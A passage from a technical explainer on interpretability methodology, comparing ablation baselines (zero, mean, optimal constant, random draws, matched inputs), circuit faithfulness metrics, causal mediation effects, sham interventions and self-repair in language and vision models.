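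The mean can mislead too. Suppose the next step also squares the difference. It then outputs 1 for both 9 and 11, so the unit has no influence. Replacing the unit's value with the mean, 10, makes the step output 0, which never happens on a real input, so the unit appears to matter. The optimal constant is 9 or 11, either of which gives no error. Li and Janson show that for squared error the mean is the best constant when the rest of the network responds linearly to the unit, but most networks are far from linear.

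The squaring step also shows that setting a unit to its mean can be a stricter test than is commonly thought. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) checks that units are irrelevant by setting them to their means, and describes this as strictly weaker than requiring that any value the unit took during training would work. That is usually fair, because a mean avoids extreme values. With the squaring step, however, the mean fails the test even though every normal value passes.

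### Lost information and spoofing

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can damage the output. Deletion removes information about the input. Spoofing inserts false information, which can make the network treat the input as a different one or leave it with a combination of signals that matches no input from its training.

They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on one unit to distinguish them. Without that unit's information, a sensible classifier would give each label a probability of 50%. Its loss, measured by KL divergence (a standard way to compare two sets of probabilities), would be $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the unit instead gets the activation from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 100% and the loss is infinite.

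To measure deletion alone, an experimenter needs a replacement that removes all the information and adds as little false information as possible. Li and Janson call a replacement a total ablation if its value is independent of the input. Zero, the mean, a random draw and the optimal constant all meet this definition. They prove that no total ablation has a lower average loss than the optimal constant. Let $g(a)$ be the average loss with the activation fixed at $a$, and let $a^*$ be the optimal constant, which minimises $g$. A random replacement $V$ that is independent of the input has an average loss of $E[g(V)]$. This is an average of values that are all at least $g(a^*)$, so it is also at least $g(a^*)$. In the example above, a random draw gives 9 or 11, each with an average error of 2, while the constant 10 has an average error of 1.

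The proof requires the replacement to be independent of the input. A replacement that varied with the input could do better than any constant, because it would restore some of the information the ablation was meant to remove. Matched inputs can restore information this way, since $\pi(x)$ usually shares most of its words with $x$.

All total ablations remove the same information, so Li and Janson attribute any loss above the minimum to spoofing. They measured spoofing in GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should continue with "John", the name that appears only once. For the median unit among 144 attention heads and 12 blocks of neurons, the loss with the optimal constant was 33.0% of the loss with the mean, 17.7% of the loss with a random draw and 11.1% of the loss with zero. Spoofing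 therefore accounted for almost nine tenths of the median unit's loss from zeroing.

Optimal ablation has limits, some of which Li and Janson acknowledge. If a unit always carries strong and exact information, there may be no neutral value for it, and even the best constant will spoof. The constant may also activate a route through the network that the task doesn't normally use, although they think complex tasks rarely have such routes. A low loss therefore shows that the network can do the task without the unit's information, not that it normally ignores the unit. The best constant also depends on which other units are ablated, so new constants have to be fitted for every combination. The constants should be fitted and tested on different inputs, or they may look better than they are.

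Another way to reduce spoofing is to train the network with random units set to zero, a technique called dropout, so that later layers learn to treat zero as a sign that a unit is missing. Li and Janson point out that this changes the network under study. Dropout also favours networks that spread the same work over many units, which makes each unit look less important and the network harder to interpret.

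### Matched inputs for a single contrast

Often the experimenter wants to know whether a unit carries one specific distinction, rather than how much the network depends on the unit overall. For example, "The keys on the table" takes "are", while "The key on the table" takes "is". To test whether a unit carries this distinction, the experimenter saves its activation on the singular phrase and inserts it while the network processes the plural one. If the network switches from "are" to "is", the unit carries grammatical number. This replacement preserves the information the two phrases share, such as topic and word position, whereas replacing the activation with its mean over all kinds of English text would remove that information as well.

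The measured effect of replacing a component's activation depends on which matched input supplies the replacement. In the sentences about Mary and John, one matched input swaps the two names, and another uses three unrelated names, so that no name appears twice. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, compared these two inputs in GPT-2 small. One attention head in the sixth layer, which helps to detect repeated names, ranked second among the 144 heads when the matched input had three names, but below the top 26 when it swapped the two. A swapped sentence still contains a repeated name, so a head that detects repetition behaves much the same in both runs, and exchanging its activation changes little.

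The choice of pair sometimes matters less. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) tried four kinds of matched input on networks that model proteins, to find the units that recognise repeated segments. The choice had a larger effect on how many units the researchers had to include than on which mechanism they found.

Good pairs take work to design because the two inputs should have the same number of tokens, so that each activation goes into the corresponding position, and because some behaviours have no natural counterpart that differs in only one respect. Li and Janson also object that a matched input can leak useful information, as explained above. In their tests, the ranking of units from the optimal constant had a rank correlation of 0.907 with the ranking from matched inputs, compared with 0.825 for the mean and 0.590 for zero. An experimenter who can't construct pairs may therefore get a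 similar ranking from an optimal constant.

### How the choice changes a circuit's score

A circuit is a set of units and connections that, according to the researchers who found it, accounts for most of a network's performance on some task. Researchers usually test this by replacing everything outside the circuit and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. For the sentences about Mary and John, they compare the scores that the network gives to the right and wrong names before it converts scores into probabilities. If the right name's score exceeds the wrong name's by $d_M$ in the full network and by $d_C$ when only the circuit works normally, the circuit's faithfulness is $d_C / d_M$, usually given as a percentage.

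The team that discovered the circuit for this task reported a faithfulness of 87%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with small changes to the method. They tried replacing connections instead of whole units, using random draws instead of means, and making replacements at every token rather than only at those that the circuit's definition left out. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others gave scores below 0%, which would mean that the circuit assigns a higher probability to the wrong name than to the right one. Random draws gave lower scores than means, and calculating the mean over more sentences raised the score.

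Even the order of averaging and dividing changed the score. Suppose the right name leads by 1 and 5 points on two sentences in the full network, and by 2 and 3 points with only the circuit. Averaging the leads first gives $2.5/3$, or 83%. Calculating each sentence's percentage first gives 200% and 60%, which average to 130%. Miller and colleagues found the same pattern on the real sentences. They also found that some sentences scored tens of thousands of percent, which happens when the full network's lead is close to zero.

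These differences could be noise around a correct answer, so Miller and colleagues turned to a network whose mechanism is known. They used Tracr, software that converts a short program into the weights of a small transformer. One such program calculates, at each position in a string, what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection in the resulting network carries only the position of each character. Positions are the same in every string, so replacing the connection's value with its value from a random other string leaves this information intact, and the connection seems unnecessary. Setting the value to zero destroys the information, so under this test the connection is essential.

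Earlier researchers defined the correct circuit by replacing components with zeros, then judged three search methods that replaced them with random draws. None of the methods fully recovered the circuit. When Miller and colleagues used random draws to define the correct circuit as well, and applied all three methods to connections, each method recovered it perfectly. They conclude that the correct circuit depends on the choice of replacement as well as on the task and the set of inputs.

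They therefore recommend using zero when the circuit should include whatever makes the network answer with a name at all. To study how the network picks the right name, given that it will answer with some name, they recommend the mean over similar sentences because it preserves what those sentences have in common.

Another of their tests, in which the network has to name which of three sports a famous athlete plays, shows spoofing clearly. When they replaced every unit with its mean, the network was right about 33% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. When they used activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it was right 0% of the time.

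The choice of replacement can also change how a manually found circuit compares with those found by automated search. Li and Janson made this comparison on the Mary and John task. When they used the mean, random draws or matched inputs as replacements, the search found smaller circuits with 84–85% lower loss than the manual circuit. When they used optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% lower loss. Much of the manual circuit's apparent failure therefore came from the values the experimenters gave the units outside it.

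### The same neurons under three replacements

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, asked whether language models use separate neurons for language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, as human brains use separate regions. For each of 46 tasks, they picked the most influential 0.1% of neurons, replaced their activations during other tasks, and recorded the drop in accuracy. They took the replacement activations from matched inputs in their main experiments, then repeated the comparison with means and zeros on one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Each cell below gives the drop in percentage points on other tasks in the same domain, followed by the drop on tasks in other domains.

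| Neurons important for | Matched input | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The main conclusion holds in all twelve cells, since the neurons always matter more within their own domain. The effect sizes are much less stable. Replacing the physical reasoning neurons causes a drop of 14.9 points with matched inputs and 1.8 with means. The formal reasoning neurons have the largest effect with matched inputs and means, but the language neurons have the largest effect with zeros.

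Han and colleagues expected the larger drops, because a matched input is "actively misleading". The matched input has a different correct answer, so its activations push the model toward a wrong one. They also chose the neurons by estimating the effect of this same substitution, which probably widens the gap. The columns for means and zeros therefore give a better estimate of how much accuracy the model would lose without these neurons' information, while the 32.9 points are better read as a measure of how strongly the neurons can steer the answer.

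Some effects are so strong that the choice of replacement makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that sees examples of addition in which every answer is one too high, and continues the pattern. When the researchers ablated the attention heads responsible for adding the extra one, the model gave the ordinary sum every time, whether they replaced the heads' outputs with zeros, means or activations matched to each problem.

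### A benchmark with a fixed baseline

When every team chooses its own replacements, nobody can tell whether a new method for finding circuits is better than an old one. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark that fixes the choice. Every input in its data sets comes with set matched inputs, and every circuit faces the same test, in which activations from the matched input replace everything outside the circuit. Faithfulness is

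$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the lead of the original input's correct answer over the matched input's correct answer, $M$ is the full network, $C$ is the circuit, and $\varnothing$ is the network with everything replaced. A circuit that behaves like the full network scores 1, and a circuit that adds nothing scores 0.

The meaning of a faithfulness score of 0 still depends on the replacement. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 points in the full network. If every activation comes from a matched input with the opposite answer, the network in effect processes that other input, and $m(\varnothing)$ is about −3. A circuit that leaves the two answers level then scores $(0 + 3)/(3 + 3) = 0.5$. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the same formula but replaces activations with their means. With means, $m(\varnothing)$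 might be about 0, and the same circuit would score 0. A faithfulness of 0.5 can therefore mean quite different things in two papers.

MIB also avoids judging a method by a single circuit. It asks each method for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them, plots faithfulness against size, and calculates two areas:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 F(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - F(C_k)\rvert\,dk$$

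Here $k$ is the share of connections in the circuit. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task better, and the circuit–model distance (CMD) measures any difference from the full network, so lower is better. The two can disagree when a circuit outperforms the network by leaving out units that work against the right answer. If faithfulness were 1.3 at every size, CPR would be an excellent 1.3, but CMD would be 0.3 rather than the ideal 0, because the circuit doesn't explain the network's weaker performance.

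The benchmark tests edge attribution patching, a fast search method, with three replacements. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, its CMD (lower is better) was 0.03 when it searched with matched inputs, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimal constants. Mueller and colleagues expected matched inputs to score best because the test uses them too. They also trained a network with a known circuit, so that they could check the connections directly. In that network, the method ranked connections slightly better with means (0.78) and optimal constants (0.77) than with matched inputs (0.73), where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. So the large CMD advantage of matched inputs doesn't show that they are better for finding the true circuit.

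### What each replacement measures in causal terms

Mediation analysis is a branch of causal inference that estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. For example, a drug might prevent strokes partly by lowering blood pressure and partly by other routes. Here $M(x)$ is the patient's blood pressure under treatment $x$, and $Y(x, m)$ is the outcome under treatment $x$ with blood pressure set to $m$. In a network, $x$ is the input, the mediator is a unit's activation, and $Y(x, m)$ equals $f(x, m)$ above.

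Replacing an activation with a constant, whether zero, the mean or the optimal one, gives $Y(x, m)$. Two such runs with different inputs and the same constant give a controlled direct effect,

$$Y(x, m) - Y(x', m)$$

which is the effect of changing the input while the unit stays fixed. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, measured one in Pythia-410M, a small open language model. They gave it long strings of letters with either 50 or 150 Bs, and recorded how the count changed its preference between the words "various" and "successful". When all the Bs came first, the preference changed by 0.239 points between the two counts. With one of the model's 384 attention heads set to zero, only about 0.02 points of that change remained.

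Such a result could mean that the head carries the count, or merely that zeroing it disrupts the later layers. So Li and colleagues also replaced the head's output with its average output from strings with the other count. If the head carries the count, this should change the preference as much as changing the letters does. The effect was almost the same, with a score of 0.974 out of 1, compared with about 0.05 for a random head from the same layer. They recommend running both tests, because other units may also preserve the preference when a head that carries the count is missing.

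Patching from a matched input $x'$ gives $Y(x, M(x'))$, the outcome under one input with the mediator at the value it takes under another. Subtracting this from the normal outcome gives the natural indirect effect,

$$Y(x, M(x)) - Y(x, M(x'))$$

*Defining and estimating causal direct and indirect effects* (2015) recounts that James Robins and Sander Greenland introduced effects of this kind in 1992 and Judea Pearl developed them in 2001. For the drug, the natural indirect effect compares a patient's outcome on the drug with the outcome they would have if they took the drug but their blood pressure were what it would have been without it.

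No doctor can observe what would have happened to a treated patient without the drug. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 130 with the drug and would have been 150 without it. Even a doctor who could set blood pressure at will wouldn't know to set it to 150, because the patient took the drug and can't repeat the same period without it.

Statisticians therefore estimate the average effect by assuming cross-world independence, which means that, among similar patients, knowing a patient's blood pressure without the drug doesn't help predict how that patient would fare on the drug at any given blood pressure. No experiment can refute this assumption, as with those behind principal strata, and *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) gives this as the main objection to it. The other standard assumptions hold in an experiment that randomises both the treatment and the mediator, as the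 textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, give a practical example in which cross-world independence fails even though the treatment affects no other cause of both the mediator and the outcome.

An experimenter can run the network on $x'$, save the activation, and insert it while running the network on $x$. The weights are the same in both runs and the computation up to the final scores is deterministic, so the experimenter can observe every term for each individual input without assuming cross-world independence. Replaying a deterministic agent from a saved state has the same advantage.

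When the replacement activation comes from a matched input, the experimenter still has to choose which input the rest of the network processes, and this choice can change the measured effect. The experimenter can run the original input and insert the activation from the matched one, or run the matched input and restore the original activation. Suppose the output is a unit's signal multiplied by a second number from elsewhere in the network. On the original input, the signal is 1 and the second number is 2, so the output is 2. On the matched input, they are −1 and 0, so the output is 0. Replacing the signal in the original run changes the output from 2 to −2, an effect of 4. Restoring it in the matched run leaves the output at 0, because the second number is still 0.

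Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that the two procedures differ by an interaction term, which measures how far the unit's effect depends on the rest of the network:

$$\text{INT} = Y(x, M(x)) - Y(x', M(x)) - Y(x, M(x')) + Y(x', M(x'))$$

In GPT-2 small, restoring the output of one head that copies the right name had an effect of 2.575 points in a sentence with unrelated names. Replacing that head's output in the normal sentence had an effect of only 0.294, because other heads can make up for much of the loss. Across all the heads, the rankings from restoring and replacing outputs agreed almost perfectly when the paired inputs differed in a single word, with a correlation of 0.996. When the Mary and John sentences were paired with sentences containing three unrelated names, the correlation was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. Experimenters can patch in both directions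 and report both numbers, which takes only two more runs per unit and pair once they have the two normal outputs.

Random draws correspond to an interventional indirect effect. Let $G_x$ be a mediator value drawn at random from those that occur under $x$, possibly in a different patient. The effect is

$$E\big[Y(x, G_x)\big] - E\big[Y(x, G_{x'})\big]$$

This definition doesn't use the value that the same patient would have had in another world, so estimating the effect doesn't require the cross-world assumption. In a network, ordinary resampling gives only one of the effect's two terms. To get the full effect, the experimenter has to use random draws in both terms, taken from inputs of the original kind for one and from inputs of the contrasting kind for the other.

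However, the interventional effect may not describe what happens in any individual. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (Miles, 2022) shows that the effect can differ from zero even when the treatment affects nobody through the mediator. Suppose the drug lowers blood pressure in half of all patients, but their risk of stroke doesn't depend on blood pressure. In the other half, low blood pressure would cut the risk from 20% to 10%, but the drug doesn't lower it. The drug therefore prevents no strokes through blood pressure. But if every patient gets a random blood pressure from the treated group, half of the second group get a low one, and that group's average risk falls to 15%. Over all patients, the interventional effect is a reduction of 2.5 percentage points.

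The same can happen in a network when a unit's activation varies on some inputs but the output depends on that activation only for other inputs. Statisticians can rarely tell whether this has happened in patients, but an experimenter can test for it in a network by replacing the unit's activation on each input with its activation on the matched input, then checking whether any individual output changes.

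### Choosing the replacement for a question

| Question | Replacement | Causal quantity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the network need anything the unit sends, including what never varies? | Zero | $Y(x, 0)$ | Zero may be a strong false signal |
| Does this task need what varies in the unit? | Mean over the task's inputs | $Y(x, m)$ at the mean | The mean may be a value that never occurs |
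| How well can the network do without the unit's information? | Optimal constant | $Y(x, m)$ at the best $m$ | Needs fitting, and may bring unused routes into play |
| Would any of the unit's normal values do? | Random other input | One term of an interventional effect | Mixes lost information with false information |
| Does the unit carry this particular difference? | Matched input | Natural indirect effect | The answer depends on the pair |

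Running two replacements on the same unit can reveal more than either alone. If zero harms performance and the mean doesn't, the network needs some constant part of the unit's output, as the Tracr network needed the positions of its characters. If random draws harm performance and the optimal constant doesn't, the network can work without the unit's information, but a wrong value disrupts it. If a value from a matched input changes the answer while the mean hardly affects it, other units probably supply enough information to answer correctly, though this one can still override them. The physical reasoning neurons in Han and colleagues' experiment fit this last pattern.

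## Checking that the baseline has not moved

The difference between the two arms of an ablation equals the missing component's contribution only if the rest of the system keeps working as it did before, and often it doesn't. The remaining parts may get inputs unlike any they received before, which can make the measured drop far larger than that contribution. They may also compensate for the missing component, which can make the drop far smaller.

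### States the network never reaches by itself

Copying a normal value into a network can still produce an abnormal state. Suppose the normal activations of two units fill a disc of radius 1 centred on (0, 0), and that one input gives the pair (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Copying the first unit's value from the first input into the second produces (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that copying always keeps the state normal only if any normal value of one unit can occur with any normal values of the others.

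Grant and colleagues also tested three popular ways of changing activations in language models. One adds the average difference between two kinds of input, and another rebuilds activations from a dictionary of learned patterns. The third, distributed alignment search, finds a direction in the activations that carries a given variable and swaps the value along it. With all three, the changed activations were further from natural ones than natural ones were from each other. The problem is therefore common across methods, but they don't report how many individual interventions it affects.

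An unnatural activation is harmless if what is unnatural about it doesn't affect later layers. For example, if the next layer depends only on the sum of two units, raising one by 5 and lowering the other by 5 makes no difference. An unnatural activation is harmful when it activates a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Grant and colleagues built a small network that outputs class A when any of three units is active. Two of them respond to natural inputs of class A, and the third is inactive on every natural input. Adding the average difference between the classes to inputs of class B makes the network output A, but for one of the two class B inputs, the switch comes entirely from the third unit. The switch therefore doesn't confirm that the network normally uses this difference to identify A.

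An intervention can also look harmless in one context and alter the answer in another, so Grant and colleagues advise testing each one in several contexts. Whether it matters that an intervention puts the network in an unnatural state also depends on the claim. If the claim is only that the intervention can steer the output, it can hold even if the network doesn't produce that output in its usual way.

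### Distance checks and what they miss

A common check measures how far the changed activation lies from those in normal runs. Straight-line distance is a poor measure because units vary together, so researchers often use Mahalanobis distance:

$$d(a) = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a-\mu)}$$

Here $a$ is the list of activations after the change, $\mu$ is their average in normal runs, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each unit varies and how closely the units vary together. Suppose two units each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are the same straight-line distance from the average, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9, because the units usually move in the same direction. The experimenter can set a threshold by calculating the distances for normal runs not used to estimate $\mu$ and $\Sigma$,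 then flag any $a$ whose distance is greater than, say, 99% of theirs.

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) builds this check into software for studying reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. The software labels a distant activation harmless if it has little effect on the score and pernicious if it has a large one. The label is a useful warning but a weak diagnosis, because changing an important unit should have a large effect even if the network uses its normal route, and a small effect in one context may become large in another.

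In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested such checks in cases where they knew the truth. They added hidden routes to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. An intervention can activate these routes, but they stay inactive on all the test prompts, so the models behave as before. Liu and Chen ran about 1.4 million interventions, and whenever one produced the intended answer, they switched the routes off to see whether the answer depended on them.

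Liu and Chen scored each check by the probability that it rates a false success, one that depended on a hidden route, as more abnormal than a genuine success. A score of 0.5 is chance, and a score below 0.5 means that the false successes looked more normal than the genuine ones. Mahalanobis distance scored between 0.28 and 0.82, depending on the model, task and type of route. Distance to the nearest natural activation scored between 0.20 and 0.62. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can alter the decision through a hidden route, while the natural route often needs a larger change.

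Their own check looks at what happens later in the network. They record the range of each later neuron in natural runs that end in the same answer, then repeat the intervention while holding every neuron within its range. If $m$ is the chosen answer's lead after the intervention, $m_c$ is its lead once the neurons are held in range, and $\tilde m$ is a typical lead on natural inputs, the score is

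$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max(0,\ m - m_c)}{\tilde m}$$

If the lead falls from 3 to 0.5 and a typical lead is 2.5, the hidden-pathway contribution (HPC) score is 1, meaning that abnormal activity produced the equivalent of a whole typical lead. This check scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the hidden route pushed individual neurons out of their ranges. On the three larger models, it scored only 0.39 to 0.70 when every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural. A version that first moves each layer's activations toward similar natural ones did better in most of these cases, scoring 0.73 to 0.85, but it was no better than guessing on one model's pronoun task.

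In models without planted routes, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions had a score above 1. This threshold detected 80–94% of the false successes that involved neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of those that involved only an unnatural combination. The low rate is therefore good evidence that standard interventions rarely rely on out-of-range neurons, but almost no evidence about whether they rely on unnatural combinations. The check also covers only neurons at the last token, and later parts of the network may compensate when those neurons are held in range.

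Interventions found by search need the most care. When Liu and Chen ran distributed alignment search on models with planted routes that pushed neurons out of range, 81–100% of the search's successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on those routes. An optimal constant is also found by search, so it needs the same check, although Liu and Chen didn't test one.

### Sham interventions

Replacing a component's output both removes information and disturbs the layers that use it. A sham intervention makes a disturbance of the same size in the same place, but without the real one's specific content. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, used one on MambaVision, an image classifier that combines attention with Mamba blocks. They replaced each block's output with its mean and recorded the change in each channel (each separate number in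 the output). For the sham, they shuffled these changes among the channels. If the real intervention shifts three channels by 3, −1 and 0, a sham might shift them by 0, 3 and −1.

In the smallest version of MambaVision, which classifies 82.2% of images correctly, removing one block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average. The sham ablations did almost the same damage. Averaged over the twelve blocks, the 90% interval for the difference ran from 0.044 points less damage with the real ablation to 0.016 points more. The ranking of the blocks therefore shows mainly where the network is sensitive to disturbance. In DeiT-Small, a classifier that uses only attention, the real ablation did up to 4.2 points more damage than the sham, so the method can detect lost content when there is enough of it. The small difference in MambaVision is partly due to how little damage removing a block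 did overall.

A sham can also be unnatural. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, performance fell by 10.1 points under the shams and only 1.4 under the real ablation, because shuffling can put large values into channels that are normally close to zero. Kousar and Zia therefore also tried shams that kept the size of each channel's change but flipped the sign of about half of them. Using several shams is better than relying on one. In the first block of Swin-T, another classifier, the real ablation seemed 1.65 points worse than a single shuffle, but only 0.32 points worse than the average of ten.

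### Whether the damage is specific to the task

A component can beat its sham and still have nothing to do with the task under study, because the network may need it for everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this with circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles and school science questions, in five language models. They zeroed each task's circuit and measured the accuracy on that task and on the other five. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the loss of accuracy on task $A$ from removing the circuit for task $B$, and there are $n$ tasks, the specificity gap is

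$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

Suppose removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing each of the five circuits for other tasks lowers it by 55, 58, 59, 61 and 62 points. The average of the five is 59, so the gap is 1 point. The addition circuit matters for addition about as much as the circuits for other tasks do.

This is roughly what happened with circuits made of whole attention heads and blocks of neurons. The average gap was 0.7 points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. Most of these circuits passed the sham test, because removing them did more harm than removing a random set with the same number of heads and blocks. But Li and Subramani drew the random sets from outside the circuit, which excluded the blocks that every task needs. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 parts,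 14 of them blocks of neurons.

Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, with average gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points, but far less consistent. With the first method, the neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit, compared with 89% for whole heads and blocks. These methods can therefore produce a circuit that describes the task as a whole or one that is specific to that task, but they didn't produce one that does both.

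A small gap has other possible explanations. The two tasks may use the same mechanism, as Li and Subramani's easy and hard science questions probably do. The gap is also close to zero whenever both removals reduce accuracy to zero, because accuracy cannot fall any further. The experimenter can test for this second explanation by removing a smaller part of each circuit.

### Self-repair

A small drop after an ablation doesn't always mean that the component does little. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes one reason, which is that later parts of a language model can make up for an ablated one. A toy model from that paper shows why the drop alone is ambiguous. The output is $y = x + f$, where $x$ normally equals the input $u$, and the experimenter sets $x$ to 0. If a backup supplies $u$ only when $x$ is missing, the output is $u$ both before and after the ablation. If a later part always subtracts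 $x$, the output is 0 both before and after. The ablation has no effect in either case, but the information reaches the output only in the first.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three attention heads in GPT-2 small that do most to supply the right name in the sentences about Mary and John. The right name's lead over the wrong one changed by only 0.28 from its original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. When they removed the backup heads as well, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the heads' separate effects.

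To separate a component's direct effect from the compensation, the experimenter can freeze the later components:

1. Run the network normally and save the activations of the later components.
2. Remove the component and let the later ones respond.
3. Remove it again, this time holding the later ones at their saved activations.

If $m$ is the normal lead, $m_{\text{free}}$ the lead in step 2 and $m_{\text{frozen}}$ the lead in step 3, then

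$$\underbrace{m - m_{\text{free}}}_{\text{total effect}} = \underbrace{(m - m_{\text{frozen}})}_{\text{direct effect}} - \underbrace{(m_{\text{free}} - m_{\text{frozen}})}_{\text{compensation}}$$

Suppose the lead is normally 2.5, and removing a component reduces it to 2.2 when later components can respond and to 1.0 when they can't. The component's direct effect is 1.5, and the later components compensate for 1.2 of it.

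Freezing everything later in the network hides a component's effect if the component acts through those later parts. A head that detects a repeated name and passes this information to later heads has a direct effect of zero, because the frozen heads keep the outputs they had before it was removed. The experimenter should therefore freeze only the components that compensate. Gong and colleagues froze only the heads they had identified as backups, and the correct name's lead fell sharply.

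A backup head may do nothing in the intact network, so looking for active heads won't find it. Gong and colleagues measured the effect of removing each head twice, once with the three main heads present and once with them gone, and looked for heads whose effect had grown. This method identified the eight known backups with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. The best method that looked only at the intact network scored 0.67. As a control, they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage. The score dropped to 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of those three main heads rather than to damage in general.

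Heads that researchers call backups don't all behave alike. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found one whose effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 after they removed the main heads, and four others whose effects hardly changed.

What causes the compensation is in dispute. Rushing and Nanda, in a 2024 study of self-repair, concluded that it was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of it is a fixed opposition that exists before any ablation. In their account, a later unit $r$ contributes

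$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

to the answer, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the earlier component's signal. It is 1 in a normal run, 0 when the signal is neutral and −1 when the signal is reversed. If $\text{own}_r$ is −0.5 and $\gamma_r$ is −1.5, the unit contributes −2 normally and −0.5 once the signal is neutral. It seems to have stepped in to help, but has only stopped pushing back so hard.

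The test used true-or-false questions in four language models. Of 81 later units, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at intermediate strengths fairly well. In GPT-2 small, the rule held for seven of the ten testable heads.

A backup head can look dormant and still follow the rule. A head with $\text{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -1$ contributes 0 in a normal run and 1 when the signal is neutral, although its response to the signal never changes. To distinguish this head from one that switches on only when the signal falls below some threshold, the experimenter has to remove the signal in stages, because a single ablation shows the head's contribution at only one reduced level of the signal.

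Compensation can also depend on how the component is removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) compares removing the heads that retrieve information from earlier text with cutting only their direct input to selected later heads. The backup heads contributed more after the full removal but not after the cut. An experimenter who blocks one connection may therefore see no compensation in a network that would compensate for losing the whole head.

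When the experimenter doesn't know which parts compensate, removing a whole group can reveal how much the parts do together. When Kousar and Zia removed all six attention blocks from the smallest MambaVision, accuracy fell by 20.6 points, seven times the sum of the losses from removing each block alone. Part of this drop could come from six disturbances adding up, so they also ran shams on all six blocks at once, shuffling the blocks of each stage in the same way. The shams lowered accuracy by 7.8 points. The remaining 12.8 points reflect content that the blocks carry together and that removing one at a time doesn't reveal.

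### Removing a part or retraining without it

Compensation within a single run is different from learning to do without a component. As with the message channel in Lowe's games, removing a part from a finished network shows how much that network relies on it, while training a new network without it shows how much the design needs it. Let $A$ stand for accuracy:

$$A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{removed}} = (A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{retrained}}) + (A_{\text{retrained}} - A_{\text{removed}})$$

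Suppose the full network scores 82%, the same network with the part removed scores 70%, and a network trained without the part scores 81%. Removing the part from the finished network lowers its score by 12 points, but training without the part recovers 11 of them.

Evidence from image classifiers suggests that the two figures can differ greatly. Kousar and Zia describe MambaOut, a network built from Mamba blocks without the state-space model, which processes an image as a sequence. Trained without that component, the network matched the original on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. By contrast, removing all the Mamba blocks from MambaVision after training lowered its score by 3.9 points. These are different networks with different parts missing, so the results don't show how much retraining MambaVision would recover. They do show how a classifier can use a mechanism that image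 classifiers don't need.

A retrained network starts from different random weights and may settle on a different solution, so a fair comparison requires training several copies of both designs with the same data and the same amount of tuning. A network without the part is also smaller, and it may do worse for that reason alone. The experimenter can control for size by putting an ordinary block with the same number of parameters in its place. Even then, a small drop in performance doesn't show that the function is unnecessary, since the new network may have learned to perform it elsewhere. The result of removing a part without retraining may also depend on which trained copy is used. Only one trained copy of each size of MambaVision is public, so Kousar and Zia couldn't check whether another copy would rely on the same blocks.

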